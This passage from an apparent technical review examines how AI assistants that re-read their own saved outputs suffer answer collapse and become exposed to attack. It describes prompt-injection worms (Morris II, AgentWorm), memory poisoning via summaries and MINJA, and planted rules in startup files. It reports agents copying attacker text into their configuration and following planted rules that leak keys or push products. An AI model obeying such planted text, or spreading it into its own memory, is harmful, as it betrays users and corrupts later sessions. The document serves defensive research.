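| Replace One | Gemini 3 Pro | 3% → 80% | 7% → 69% |
| Replace One | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2% → 92% | 11% → 98% |

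The larger Search run covers 844 simulations, more than half of the total, so the headline figure mostly reflects the most realistic design. Answers did not collapse in the control run without self-authored articles, so repetition alone does not explain the result.

A single self-authored article caused most of the collapse. After the first round of Replace One, when one of the five to ten sources was self-authored, 22.8 percent of entity questions had collapsed, compared with 28.7 percent in Replace All, where every source was already self-authored.

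Gemini 3 Pro collapsed less often than the other models, but most of the confidence intervals overlap, and the models did not start from the same material. Druck and Smith gave the GPT models the pages that ChatGPT had cited for each question, and gave Gemini and Claude the pages from Google's AI Overviews. The comparison supports the claim that collapse is not limited to one company's models, but it does not support ranking them.

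Chance partly determines which items survive a collapse. Druck and Smith ran the question about Twitch streamers nine times, and different streamers remained each time. Items named in all ten original answers still dropped out of the final answers in about 7 to 10 percent of cases, and items named in only a few dropped out very often. Questions whose first answers were long and named many items collapsed less, though the correlation is modest (−0.34 between the number of distinct items named at the start and eventual collapse). If the building firm's assistant recycled its reports, a good adhesive could disappear from its recommendations only because the first report on file omitted it.

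The simulations may understate the problem for a firm that ingests its assistant's reports. In early trials, Druck and Smith fed the model's raw answers back as sources and saw faster and more frequent collapse. They switched to articles because the raw answers looked so unlike the surrounding web pages. Automatically ingested reports resemble raw answers more than those articles do. Larger passages also sped up collapse, so how a store splits its documents matters.

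### Several models sharing one store

In those simulations, the only generated text a model retrieved was its own. *LLM Web Dynamics* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) had three models from different companies share one store. The models were versions of Llama 3.1, DeepSeek and Mistral with seven or eight billion parameters each. The store began with 20 posts about cryptocurrency, 7 positive, 7 neutral and 6 negative. At each step, every model read a random half of the store, wrote 40 one-sentence answers about the future prospects of Bitcoin, and added one of them to the store. After 60 steps, the models had written 180 of the 200 posts.

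Wang and colleagues measured agreement by converting all the answers to embeddings, averaging them for each model, and measuring the distances between the three averages. The combined distance fell from over 20 to around 5. At the start, one model predicted a stable price of around $30,000, another wrote about large companies adopting cryptocurrency, and the third discussed stablecoins and central-bank currencies. At the end, all three gave nearly the same sentence about mainstream adoption, institutional interest and market volatility. The embeddings of each model's 40 answers had also become tightly clustered.

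The answers in this experiment converged even though every model read a random selection of posts, so the accumulation of generated posts was enough to cause convergence without a search engine favouring them. The experiment also suggests that a firm would not avoid the problem by using one model to write reports and another to answer questions.

Wang and colleagues also prove a version of the result for a much simpler system. Each model becomes a mixture of fixed bell curves, and it can change only the weights, meaning how often it draws from each curve. Models add samples to a shared store and adjust their weights toward what they read there. If a model reads *k* points per step and moves 1/*k* of the way toward each, the expected gap between any two models' weights shrinks at every step by a factor of about

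(1 − 1/*k*)^*k* ≈ 1/*e* ≈ 0.37

when *k* is large. Every model moves toward the same store average, so the part that made it different fades. The proof establishes less than the experiment seems to show. It assumes that the store starts empty and that the curves barely overlap, and its conclusion is that the models come to match each other. Two models that both split their weight evenly between two curves match perfectly and are still varied.

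The experiment was run once, on one question, with no comparison in which people rather than models wrote the new posts. By the end, each model was reading 100 posts instead of 10. Larger random samples from the same store resemble each other more, so some convergence might have occurred with human posts too.

### Why a model cites its own article

The self-authored articles in Druck and Smith's simulations had far more influence than their number would suggest. To find out why, Druck and Smith looked at entity questions in the second round of Replace One, when there was one self-authored article among the original sources. They used GPTZero, a commercial AI-text detector, to sort the originals into human-written and AI-written. Answers cited the self-authored articles 38.9 percent of the time, the AI-written originals 9.4 percent, and the human-written originals 7.4 percent.

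The detector classified about 40 percent of the original sources as AI-written, but only about 3 percent of the entity questions had collapsed at the start. Text therefore does not cause collapse merely because an AI system wrote it.

Quality alone doesn't seem to explain why answers cited the self-authored articles more often. Druck and Smith had GPT-5.2 score each source from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. The self-authored articles scored higher on most, with the largest gap, 1.23 points, on whether the source answers the question directly, but the two groups tied on accuracy. Among the 193 sources with full marks for directness, organization and relevance, answers cited the self-authored ones 38.2 percent of the time and the originals 13.3 percent. In a linear regression that controlled for all eight scores, self-authorship added 26 percentage points to the citation rate (95 percent confidence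 interval, 23 to 29). Being an AI-written original made no detectable difference.

Druck and Smith interpret this as self-bias, consistent with earlier research in which models acting as judges rated their own writing more highly. They acknowledge that the experiment cannot separate style from content. A self-authored article is the model's previous answer to the same question, based on the same sources. When the model reads those sources again and reaches similar conclusions, that article supports more of the sentences in its new answer than any other source does. The model might cite the article just as often if a person had written up the same answer. To help separate the two explanations, Druck and Smith propose including an article with a different answer and giving one model another model's articles.

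For the building firm, the distinction matters little in practice, because a saved report has both the assistant's style and its conclusions. An output firewall keeps out the kind of document that drew the most citations in these experiments. It would still let in AI-written pages from elsewhere if someone put them in the source folder. The evidence on those pages is more reassuring, although Druck and Smith did not test adding them round after round.

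### Why search returns generated text

In 2024, Dai and colleagues reported that neural retrievers, the search models that compare embeddings, rank text written by language models above human text with the same meaning. They named this source bias. Researchers have since disagreed about its cause and about whether it is a general property of neural search.

The basic experiment takes a collection of human-written passages, has a language model rewrite each one without changing its meaning, and mixes the two versions in one store. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, reused Dai and colleagues' collections, in which Llama 2 had rewritten passages from SciFact (scientific claims) and from NQ. They scored the ranking twice with NDCG, a standard measure that gives more credit the nearer a relevant passage is to the top. The score *H*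 counts only the human versions as relevant and *L* only the rewritten ones. The bias is the difference as a percentage of the average:

Relative Δ = 100 × (*H* − *L*) / ((*H* + *L*) / 2)

A negative value means that the rewritten versions rank higher. The paper's formula divides by the sum of the two scores, but its reported values match division by their average. For example, the retriever Contriever scored 24.0 for human passages and 31.0 for rewritten ones on SciFact when only the top result counted, which gives −25.5.

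All four retrievers that Xion and Nejdl took over from the earlier work favoured rewritten text on both collections, which matches the original finding. Retrievers usually learn in two stages, first from large amounts of unlabelled text and then from pairs of questions and passages that people have marked as relevant. All four had completed the second stage, called fine-tuning, on MS MARCO, the usual dataset for it. Xion and Nejdl therefore tested retrievers that had completed only the first stage, and these showed no common direction. Contriever favoured human text on both collections (+19.9 and +17.7), while E5 strongly favoured rewritten text on SciFact (−117.2) and favoured human text on NQ (+51.0).

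Fine-tuning on MS MARCO then reversed Contriever's preference, to −25.5 and −22.6. Xion and Nejdl call this shift consistent. When only the top result counts, seven of their eight combinations of retriever and collection ended up favouring rewritten text, and the exception leaned slightly toward human text. Contriever's score also depended on the training text, moving to +96.4 after fine-tuning on the human passages of NQ and to −49.7 after fine-tuning on rewritten versions of the same passages. Xion and Nejdl warn of a second feedback loop, in which developers train retrievers on web text that is increasingly generated, and the retrievers then rank generated text higher.

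The cause of source bias is still in dispute. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) attributes it to neural retrievers overrating text with low perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. Generated text usually has low perplexity because models choose likely words. Xion and Nejdl tested this explanation by measuring perplexity through each retriever's own internal representation and checking whether the lower-perplexity version of a passage also got the higher relevance score. It did about 50 percent of the time, as expected by chance, and 42.2 percent of the time for Contriever on SciFact. This is evidence against the explanation, but it isn't conclusive. To measure perplexity, they had to attach a word-predicting component from the original pretrained model to a retriever that had changed during fine-tuning, so the measurements may be unreliable.

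*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) proposes that retrievers learn a shortcut from labelled data in which certain surface features of the writing correlate with being marked relevant. Generated text happens to have these features. This would explain why the bias appears mostly during fine-tuning, and why its direction depends on the dataset. The paper also lists two older explanations: retrievers and language models have similar architectures, and generated text has a different statistical distribution from human text.

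Source bias in the strict sense is a preference for generated text over human-written text with the same meaning, and it cannot explain everything in the simulations. BM25 only matches words and is not trained, so it cannot have learned to favor generated prose. Yet it gave polished articles 68 percent of the top ten places in the experiment by Yu and colleagues, whose prompt asked for distinctive keywords from the original pages, which BM25 rewards. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the documents directly answered the question that the system then searched for, so many of them deserved a high rank. A saved report can gain from both relevance and style, because it addresses a question that staff ask and, depending on the embedding model's training, its style may raise its rank further. The firm could measure the effect of style by having a model paraphrase a sample of its own documents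 and checking which versions its search ranks higher.

### What the designs leave out

Druck and Smith define collapse as agreement among answers, but answers that agree can still be correct. Ten identical lists of fire-rated adhesives, for example, could all be right. None of Druck and Smith's measurements shows that answers became less accurate. Chen and colleagues provide the evidence that recycling preserves mistakes, but in their work the number of mistakes did not grow unless someone planted them.

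Language models also did much of the scoring. Yu and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to judge answers and documents, and smaller models of the same family to write the articles, rank them and answer the questions. They chose a larger judge partly to reduce the risk that a model would favour its own output. Druck and Smith used GPT-5.2 to decide whether two answers were paraphrases and to rate the quality of each source. They defend using a model for the quality ratings because a model also decides what to cite, which makes its judgment the relevant one. Chen and colleagues instead counted an answer as right if it contained the correct string. When they compared this test with GPT-3.5-Turbo's judgments, the correlation for correct answers ranged from 0.53 to 0.84 across the question sets, so neither method is precise.

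Druck and Smith work at Graphite, a search-marketing firm, and took some of their questions from its tool for tracking prompts. They note that marketers target entity questions when trying to get products into AI answers. They have published their raw data, so others can check the analysis. But their questions lean toward lists of brands and products, so the results may not carry over to tasks such as diagnosis or legal summaries.

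The simulations also repeat the same question in every round and add documents that answer exactly that question. In the building firm, the June question about adhesives would be similar to the March one but not identical, and most reports would be about something else. Recycling in such a store should be slower and patchier than in the simulations, though none of them measured how much.

Chen and colleagues, Yu and colleagues, and Druck and Smith all kept the human documents fixed while adding generated ones. Druck and Smith acknowledge that other content would continue to appear, but say that simulating it would have added too many arbitrary settings. This omission probably exaggerates collapse, since new documents could bring back a lost option or contradict an old error.

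Garetto, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Information Retrieval in the Age of Generative AI*, include fresh human answers in a mathematical model, with no language models running. They imagine a topic so new that no information about it exists yet. Competing answers, good and bad, enter as coloured tokens, and the tokens multiply as people post on the web, search engines index the posts, developers train models on them, and users post some of the models' answers back. Each of these steps filters for quality to some degree. If *q* is an answer's true quality, scaled so that the qualities of all answers add up to 1, the probability that a step adds another copy of answer *c* is

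*r*(*c*) = (*q*(*c*) + *C*) / Σ (*q*(*i*) + *C*)

where the sum runs over all the answers and *C* describes how careless the step is. Take three answers with qualities 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. At *C* = 0, the bad answer gets through with a probability of 10 percent. At *C* = 1 this rises to 27.5 percent, and for very large *C* it approaches a third, the same as for the others. At the building firm, promotion by an engineer who checks the test certificate would be a step with a low *C*, and a file watcher that ingests every report would be one with a very high *C*.

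Garetto and colleagues conclude that people's growing use of and reliance on generative AI can outpace human verification and let inaccurate answers spread. They also examined computer science and mathematics questions and answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and found that good answers to new and difficult questions take considerable time and human effort.

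## Attack experiments in which injected text passes through a model's output

None of the simulations planted an instruction, which can get lost at several points. At the building firm, the pale line of type would have to get into the March report, a later search would have to return that report, and the model reading it would have to treat the line as an order. The chance that a planted instruction completes this loop once is a product:

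*P*(loop) = *P*(written) × *P*(returned, if written) × *P*(followed, if returned)

An output firewall makes the middle probability zero for the vector store. Security researchers have measured some of the probabilities in this product in attacks on email assistants, on agents that message one another, and on agents with memory. Depending on the attack, the model copies the planted text, rewords or summarizes it, or works the attacker's claim into its own reasoning.

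### Text that copies itself

A computer worm is a program that spreads copies of itself from machine to machine. In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) built one, Morris II, out of plain text. It attacked simulated email assistants that saved messages in a RAG store and retrieved them when writing new mail. The attacker's message contained instructions to repeat the message in the output and carry out a harmful task. When an assistant retrieved the message and followed the instructions, the email it wrote carried a copy to the next assistant, which also stored it.

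*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) reviews the updated version of the study. In the study, researchers filled the stores with 2,000 messages from 20 employees of the defunct energy company Enron. In one configuration, about one in five messages that an assistant generated compromised a new assistant. The researchers also passed the text through a chain of 20 handovers from one assistant to another. The share of cases in which the text both copied itself and leaked private data stayed near 100 percent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell to 64 percent with Gemini 1.5 Pro. If the 64 percent counts chains that were still intact at the end, each handover succeeded about 98 percent of the time. Both models are now old, so the figures are weak evidence about current assistants.

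The worm needed an application that indexed incoming mail automatically, retrieved the planted message for a later task, and let the model's output reach another assistant. In some workflows, someone also had to send the draft. Cohen and colleagues describe the attack as "zero-click", which Matsuoka takes to mean only that the recipient opens no link or attachment. He adds that the researchers built the email clients themselves, and that the leaked data went to other users along the chain and not all of it reached the attacker. The study shows that such a worm is feasible, but nobody has observed one spreading this way on public email systems.

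Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, placed malicious text in 11 standard search collections and found that natural questions never retrieved it unless the attacker had written it to be retrieved. Recycling might remove this obstacle, because an instruction in a report on fire-rated adhesives would be retrieved whenever the report was. None of these experiments tested this.

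Copying also makes an attack easier to detect. Cohen and colleagues built a detector, Virtual Donkey, that looks for suspicious similarity between a model's input and its output. In their test, it caught every attack and raised false alarms on 1.5 percent of harmless items. This approach has trouble when a model rewords the text. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), which tests a later detector from the same line of research, finds that an output can share little wording with its source and still carry an instruction that changes what the next agent does.

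### Text that a model rewords

OpenClaw is an open-source platform for running an AI agent on one's own computer, with access to files, a command line and messaging apps. It had more than 40,000 active installations in April 2026. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested whether planted text could spread between OpenClaw agents on an isolated network. They infected the first agent by hand and did not intervene after that. The agents could make up to three attempts of eight conversational turns each.

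A trial counted as a success if the new agent wrote the planted text into its startup file, ran the attacker's command after a restart, and passed the text on. The attack succeeded in 63 percent of 2,250 trials with five models, and rates ranged from 40 percent for Kimi-K2.5 to 84 percent for Minimax-M2.5. An adapted version of the attack succeeded in 57 percent of 60 trials on Hermes Agent, a separately developed framework.

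The text persisted in a file called AGENTS.md, which holds an agent's operating rules. OpenClaw loads this file into the model's context at the start of every session, so the planted text reached the model without a search. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues restarted infected agents five times, and the text was still in the file in all 90 trials. Depending on how the text had arrived, the agents carried out its command after 78 to 90 percent of restarts.

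Zhang and colleagues compared three ways for the injected text to spread, and their comparison gives the clearest evidence on how rewording affects an instruction. An infected agent could share a link to a web page, recommend a "skill" (an add-on package from a public marketplace), or write out the instructions in a message. Every new victim of the link or the skill fetched the same original file, whereas each agent's model had to write the text again to pass it on in a message.

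| How the text travelled | Success in the main test | Success per hop | Average chain, out of 5 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link to a web page | 51% | 86% | 4.1 |
| Skill package | 82% | 96% | 4.8 |
| Message written by the agent | 55% | 74% | 3.0 |

As the instructions were rewritten, they weakened from a coordinator's order to a peer's suggestion, and the details of what to change grew vaguer. If 74 percent of chains survived each hop, about 30 percent would survive four hops, compared with about 85 percent at a rate of 96 percent per hop. That loss protects a large network better than it protects the building firm, where the instruction has to survive only one rewriting to reach a colleague in June.

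The 74 percent probably overstates how well an instruction would survive an ordinary summary. The attack had agents check the copy against the original, which someone summarizing a web page has no reason to do. The hop tests also seem to have used Minimax-M2.5, the default model and the one that complied most often. Zhang and colleagues expect the attack to spread more slowly on real platforms, where people may notice a strange request and other messages compete for the agent's attention.

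They also tested defences on four of the models. Written warnings helped somewhat. The strictest, which told agents never to change their own configuration because of a message, a web page or a skill, reduced the attack's overall success rate from 65 to 37 percent. Restricting the command line stopped the attacker's commands, but 75 percent of agents still saved the text and 70 percent still passed it on.

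Only a sandbox stopped the spread completely. It runs the agent's tools in a temporary container and discards any file changes when the session ends, so the planted text never reached the real startup file. Of all the experiments here, this comes closest to testing an output firewall, because it keeps what the model writes out of what it later reads. It is less selective than a firewall, though, since it also discards useful files. OpenClaw includes the option, but none of the 82 public configuration files that Zhang and colleagues could analyse enabled it.

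### Summaries that become memory

Agents with memory regularly write summaries like the March report. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four ways outside text enters an agent's long-term memory. The text can explicitly command the agent to remember something. The developer's standing instructions can tell the agent to save whatever seems relevant. The system can automatically summarize a conversation when it grows too long or the session ends, which is called compaction. The agent can also turn a completed task into a reusable procedure.

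In the last three cases the model decides what to store, usually in its own words. Compaction is especially vulnerable because its prompts typically don't ask the model to separate trusted sources from untrusted ones. A summary can therefore mix text from a web page with text from the user without marking which is which.

Dash and colleagues built a benchmark of 3,240 attack cases and ran it on OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, both using GPT-OSS-120B. After each session, another model checked whether the agent's memory contained the planted instruction or a paraphrase of it. If it did, they opened a new session, asked a related question, and checked whether the response reflected the instruction. The share of attacks that reached memory corresponds to *P*(written), and the share of those that were then reflected in a response corresponds to the other two factors combined. Their product is the share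 of attacks that completed the loop.

| Planted text | OpenClaw: written | Acted on later | Whole loop | Hermes: written | Acted on later | Whole loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command to remember | 18.3% | 44.2% | 8.1% | 42.7% | 86.3% | 36.8% |
| Command that waits for the user to agree to something | 67.9% | 13.8% | 9.4% | 76.0% | 92.8% | 70.5% |
| Repeated message, stored through compaction | 45.1% | 11.3% | 5.1% | 85.2% | 69.9% | 59.5% |
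| False fact worded as ordinary information | 8.3% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 64.5% | 42.1% | 27.2% |
| Invented record of a past success | 31.7% | 11.7% | 3.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% | 26.0% |
| Extra step in a saved procedure | – | – | – | 58.3% | 61.7% | 36.0% |

OpenClaw has no equivalent of the last route. When the text passed through automatic summarizing, the loop closed in about 5 percent of attacks on OpenClaw and about 60 percent on Hermes. The model and the planted text were the same, so the gap comes from how the two agents handle memory. Hermes writes to memory more readily and starts to condense it at 2,200 characters. It also copies its whole memory into the context of each new session, so a planted instruction that gets into memory is almost certain to be in the model's context next time. OpenClaw consults its memory only when the agent calls a search tool.

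These rates are a limited guide to what would happen at the building firm. Dash and colleagues tested only one model. For email, Slack and web browsing, they pasted the planted text into the conversation in a block labelled as untrusted, whereas a real agent would have fetched it with a tool. The compaction attack also relied on repetition, which the summarizing model treated as a sign of importance, so a single pale line on one page might survive less often.

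PromptArmor, the best of the four prompt injection scanners tested, detected 84 percent of attacks with recognizable signs, such as open commands, and 43 percent of those that read as normal content, like the claim about the fire test. It wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless inputs. Dash and colleagues recommend recording the origin of each memory entry so that an agent can discount or quarantine entries from untrusted sources.

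### Poison in the agent's own reasoning

Some agents save each question with the reasoning they used to answer it, and retrieve similar records later as examples. In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed that an ordinary user can corrupt such a memory without any access to it, using an attack called MINJA.

In one test, the agent answered questions about hospital records. The attacker asked it questions worded to make it reason that one patient's data was stored under another patient's number, and the agent saved that reasoning with the question. When someone else later asked about the first patient, the agent retrieved the saved record, followed its example, and looked up the wrong patient. By the end of the attack, the stored question looked ordinary and only the agent's reasoning contained the false link.

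Dong and colleagues tested three agents running on GPT-4 or GPT-4o, one each for medical records, online shopping and multiple-choice questions. On average, 98.2 percent of the attacker's questions produced the intended false reasoning, and 76.8 percent of the victims' later questions led to the error the attacker wanted. The second rate ranged from 57 percent on the hospital database MIMIC-III to 98.9 percent for the shopping agent with GPT-4o.

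The memories were small. The medical agent started with four records and the other two with none. During each attack, the agent received 50 harmless questions and 15 from the attacker in random order (30 and 10 for the multiple-choice agent). The attacker submitted each of their questions in several versions. The attacker's records therefore made up at least a fifth of the medical agent's memory.

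Adding harmless records helped much in only one case out of three. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of harmless questions from 25 to 100, the attack's success on MIMIC-III fell from 68.9 to 31.1 percent. On a second hospital database, eICU, it fell only from 95.6 to 88.9 percent, and on the shopping site it hardly changed. None of the harmless questions concerned the patient, drug or product under attack, so they didn't compete closely with the poisoned records.

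Competition from correct records made a much larger difference in a partial replication by Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*. With an empty memory, the attack succeeded 62 percent of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 52.9 percent with Llama-3.1-8B. When the memory already held six correct records, two of them about the targeted patient, the success rates fell to 6.7 percent and zero. They rose to 38 and 27.3 percent when the agent retrieved ten records per question instead of three, because the poisoned records then got back into the context.

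Sunil and colleagues conclude that the attack would be very difficult in a real hospital system with millions of records, but their results support a narrower claim. They used one pair of patients and one target question. Their agent judged similarity by counting the character changes needed to turn one question into another, which favours any stored question that names the same patient. Together, the two studies suggest that correct records on the same subject protect a store more than its total size does. A firm with thousands of documents may have just one about a particular adhesive, so a poisoned record on that adhesive would compete with only that document.

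The shopping agent saved a record only if the user was satisfied with the result, but user approval doesn't protect against this attack because the user is the attacker. For the same reason, the engineer who promotes a report at the building firm should not rely on the word of whoever asked for it.

Dong and colleagues also had GPT-4o screen the questions before the agent saw them. With an instruction tailored to the medical attack, GPT-4o caught 131 of 135 malicious questions on MIMIC-III and none of the 135 on the shopping site. With a general instruction to flag anything risky, it caught 53 of the 135 on the shopping site, but it also flagged 34 of 50 harmless questions on MIMIC-III.

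### Which attacks depend on stored outputs

The attacks differ in whether the text that returns is the agent's output, and in how it returns. The table compares two restrictions. The first keeps everything the assistant writes out of the vector store but still allows it to keep memory and configuration files. The second prevents the assistant from reading back anything it wrote.

| Attack | What comes back | Nothing it writes enters the vector store | It never reads back what it wrote |
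|---|---|---|---|
| MINJA | The agent's saved reasoning | Fails if the records are in that store | Fails |
| Memory poisoning through summaries | Notes in agent memory | Works if memory is separate | Fails in later sessions |
| AgentWorm | A startup file the agent edited | Works | Cannot persist |
| Morris II | Email written by another assistant | Works | Works |
| AgentPoison | Records the attacker inserted directly | Works | Works |

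MINJA depends on stored outputs more than any of the other attacks, because the attacker can't write to the memory and has to get the agent to write the poisoned record itself. If the agent didn't save its reasoning, the attacker's questions would have no effect on anyone else's answers. But these agents save past work to do better on later tasks, so this defence would give up some of that improvement.

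The memory attacks and AgentWorm fail only under the second restriction, which few developers would accept in full because an agent that can't read its own notes has no long-term memory. AgentWorm's sandbox result directly supports its entry in the table. The entries for the other attacks are inferred from their designs, since no one seems to have run them both with and without stored outputs.

Morris II gets past both restrictions because each assistant reads a message that a different assistant wrote, which its store treats as incoming mail. The worm depends on automatic indexing, so a firm can stop it by applying the rule for the source folder to mail as well, so that no message enters the index until a person puts it there. Staff could then no longer search recent mail through the assistant. Requiring a person to read each draft before it goes out would protect the firm's correspondents.

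In AgentPoison, the attacker adds malicious examples directly to an agent's memory or knowledge base, without going through the model's output. The examples are written so that a chosen trigger in a question retrieves them. According to Matsuoka, the attack succeeded more than 80 percent of the time on average with less than 0.1 percent of the records poisoned. An output firewall doesn't stop someone who can already write to the source folder, so the firm has to control that access separately.

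None of these experiments follows the building firm's whole route, from a web page to a saved report, into the index, and then into an answer to a different person's question. The experiment on the report-writing program Co-STORM measured only the first step, from web page to report. Dash and colleagues measured both the writing of poisoned notes and their later use, but in one agent's memory, where a note competes for retrieval with far fewer entries than a report does in a store of a thousand documents.

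## How the separation fails: saved files that are read back

An output firewall keeps the March report out of the vector store, but a model can still read the saved file directly. A saved file is safe only while no model with authority reads it again. A model has authority if it can take actions, such as sending mail or changing files, or if people rely on its answers. Backing up the report does no harm, but an agent that can open the output folder can bring back the false fire test with a single search.

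Most of the evidence on these failures comes from source code and product documentation. These can establish that text in a saved file can reach the model, but not how often planted text does. Only a few experiments have measured that.

### A write, a read and an action

Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, looked for such routes in the source code of three open-source agent frameworks, whose names they withhold until the maintainers have had time to fix the problems. They define the danger as three events in a fixed order:

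*W*(*f*) ≺ *R*(*f*) ≺ *A*

The symbol ≺ means "happens before". *W* is a tainted write to a file *f*, which adds text that an attacker supplied or that a model wrote after reading such text. *R* is an exposed read, which puts the file's contents, or a free-form summary of them, into a model's context or another program that acts on them. Adding the file to a RAG system's search results counts as an exposed read. *A* is a high-risk action that can make the text persist, spread or take effect, such as changing memory, running a command or messaging another agent. If a local program reads the file and returns only an error code or a checksum, the read is "opaque" and harmless.

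Ordinary permissions can't express a rule against writing a file and later reading it back. An agent needs to do both, so an administrator has to allow both, but they are dangerous in that order, and months can pass between them. Zha and Wang tested the permission settings of one framework. Switching off messaging stopped planted text from spreading but not from persisting, and switching off file writing did the reverse. Switching off both stopped the attack, but also the agent's normal work.

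They conclude that reading can be more dangerous than writing in these systems. Administrators usually restrict reads to protect secrets and restrict writes to keep data correct. But what a language model reads can change what it does next, so a read can corrupt the system too. The March report does no damage until the assistant opens it in June.

Zha and Wang's tool finds the routes by mapping a program's calls, data flows and file operations, then following the data from each file read to the places where the program assembles a prompt. Across three frameworks, it found 31 files or stores (11, 12 and 8) that the agent can write under its normal permissions and that later reach a model. Zha and Wang call these "carriers", and they include memory files, identity files and lists of scheduled tasks. The text of 26 carriers enters the user prompt, which normally holds the current request. The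 text of the other five enters the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions.

In all three frameworks, models followed planted text more often when it arrived through the user prompt. Zha and Wang give the rates only as "High" and "Lower" and leave the measurements to a later version, so the size of the difference is unknown. They suggest that models treat the user's turn as a direct request and give extra weight to text close to where the reply begins. The first explanation doesn't quite fit the training method they cite for it, which teaches models to prioritize the system prompt.

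They also ran the whole sequence. In each framework, one message from an account without special rights led to a chain of three infected agents without anyone intervening, and a chain across different frameworks also worked. They report that GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both older models, complied 100 percent of the time, but they don't give the number of trials. The code analysis is stronger evidence, because a path from a file to a prompt is either in the code or not. Whether a particular installation is exposed still depends on its settings.

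### Refusing the read

Zha and Wang's defence, RTW-A, interrupts the sequence at a different point for each kind of text.

| What the agent reads | What RTW-A does |
|---|---|
| Identity and policy files | The agent cannot change them while it runs. Administrators update them through a trusted channel. |
| Ordinary working files | The agent may write them. Once a file is tainted, the runtime (the program that runs the agent) refuses to show it to a model that can still take high-risk actions. |
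| Notes for the current task | The agent can write them for a fixed period, after which its access expires. |
| Long-term memory | New notes wait in a separate store that no session loads. The runtime admits a note only if it has a fixed format, an allowed source and scope, low authority and an expiry date. |
| Web pages, emails and other agents' messages | The agent may read them. Afterwards, the runtime blocks high-risk actions or asks a person to approve them. |

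The rule for working files comes from a condition on order. For any file, the history of exposed reads and tainted writes must have the form

*R R … R W W … W*

so that no model reads the file after tainted text has gone into it. The runtime enforces a looser version, which allows a later read if it has first taken away the model's ability to do harm. Programs that only validate or parse the file can always read it.

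According to the theorem, no attacker-controlled content can complete the sequence of write, read and action under RTW-A, across any number of agents or files. The proof has two cases. If the text comes back through a file, a tainted write came before the read, so the runtime refuses the read. If the text arrives from outside for the first time, the runtime marks the model's session as contaminated and refuses the action.

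The guarantee depends on several assumptions. Every exposed read and every high-risk action has to pass through the runtime. Taint labels have to persist across sessions and stay with a file when it is renamed. The system has to know at the start which files are clean, and it has to treat everything a contaminated model writes as tainted. Only something outside the model may remove a label. These assumptions can fail in ordinary use. If a colleague pastes the March report into a new document, the label may not follow, and an agent with an unmonitored command line can read files without going through the runtime. The proof also assumes that the runtime refuses the high-risk action, but the design lets a person approve it.

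Even if every assumption holds, the theorem doesn't prevent the false fire test from reaching the engineer's colleague. Zha and Wang don't list answering a question as a high-risk action, and they explicitly let a contaminated model keep summarizing. So in June, an assistant with reduced permissions could still read the March report and tell the colleague that the adhesive passed. RTW-A stops planted text from taking control of an agent or spreading by itself. An output firewall stops false facts as well as instructions, but only when they pass through the index.

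Zha and Wang tested the defence on one of the three frameworks. It blocked every attack they had demonstrated, and they say that agents could still do their ordinary work. They don't report the number of attempts or any measurement of delay or lost work, so the test shows only that the defence can work. They acknowledge that the fixed format makes long-term memory less expressive.

### Files that load at startup

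Many agents read certain files at the start of every session without searching for them. According to Anthropic's documentation, its coding agent, Claude Code, loads instruction files called CLAUDE.md at launch from the working folder and every folder above it. In local sessions it also loads, by default, up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index to notes that the model wrote in earlier sessions. The model opens the notes themselves when it needs them. They stay on disk until the user or the model deletes them, because the routine that clears out old transcripts skips the memory folder.

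A saved report can end up in the text the assistant loads at startup without any attack. A CLAUDE.md file can import other files by naming them, and those files can import more, up to four levels deep. If an engineer imports the March report so that the assistant remembers the adhesive research, every later session starts with the false fire test in its context. Claude Code asks for approval the first time a project imports a file from outside the working folder, but not when the report is saved inside that folder.

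*Bad Memory* tested what agents do when files of this kind already contain planted text. The experiments ran Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex in the simulated workspace of an invented software engineer. Each model had ten trials with each of three planted rules, and the table shows the number of trials in which it followed the rule.

| Planted rule | Where it was | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
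|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add code that exposes a private key | Startup file | 8 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Install an old package with known security holes | Project notes | 10 | 9 | 0 | 8 |
| Recommend one brand of credit card | Behaviour file | 1 | 0 | 4 | 10 |

The credit card rule most resembles the pale line of type, since both tell the assistant to recommend a product. GPT-5.5 followed the rule every time and Opus 4.7 never did. The workspace also contained a rule favouring brand-neutral advice, and Opus cited the conflict when explaining one refusal. The building firm's assistant may have no such rule. Each planted rule was in a different file, so the results can't show which type of file is most dangerous.

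The experiments began with the rules already in place. In some preliminary attempts, outside content did not easily get the agents to change their own files. AgentWorm did so on a different platform, so the protection depends on the product.

Refusing to follow a planted rule did not remove it from the file. In ten sequences of consecutive sessions, Opus never exposed the private key, but that rule was still in the startup file at the end of every sequence. It also left the credit card rule in nine of the ten, and in one response it warned the user and asked whether to delete the rule. The remaining rules would still be there for a weaker model in a later session. In the trials that planted only the package rule, GPT-5.2 never installed the old package, but it did not recognize the instruction as malicious. In one case it copied the instruction into the startup file from the project notes,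 which it opened only when they seemed relevant.

In Claude Code, the command `/context all` lists the instruction files that loaded at launch, and `/memory` opens these files and the model's own notes. Files in subfolders load later, when the model first works there, so the firm should also turn on the hook (a script that runs at a set point) that logs each instruction file as it loads. If a report appears in any of these places, the separation has failed. Anthropic warns that Claude treats instructions in these files as context, not as enforced settings, so a line telling the assistant to ignore old reports is weaker than turning off automatic notes or using a hook to block the read.

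### Folders that an agent can search

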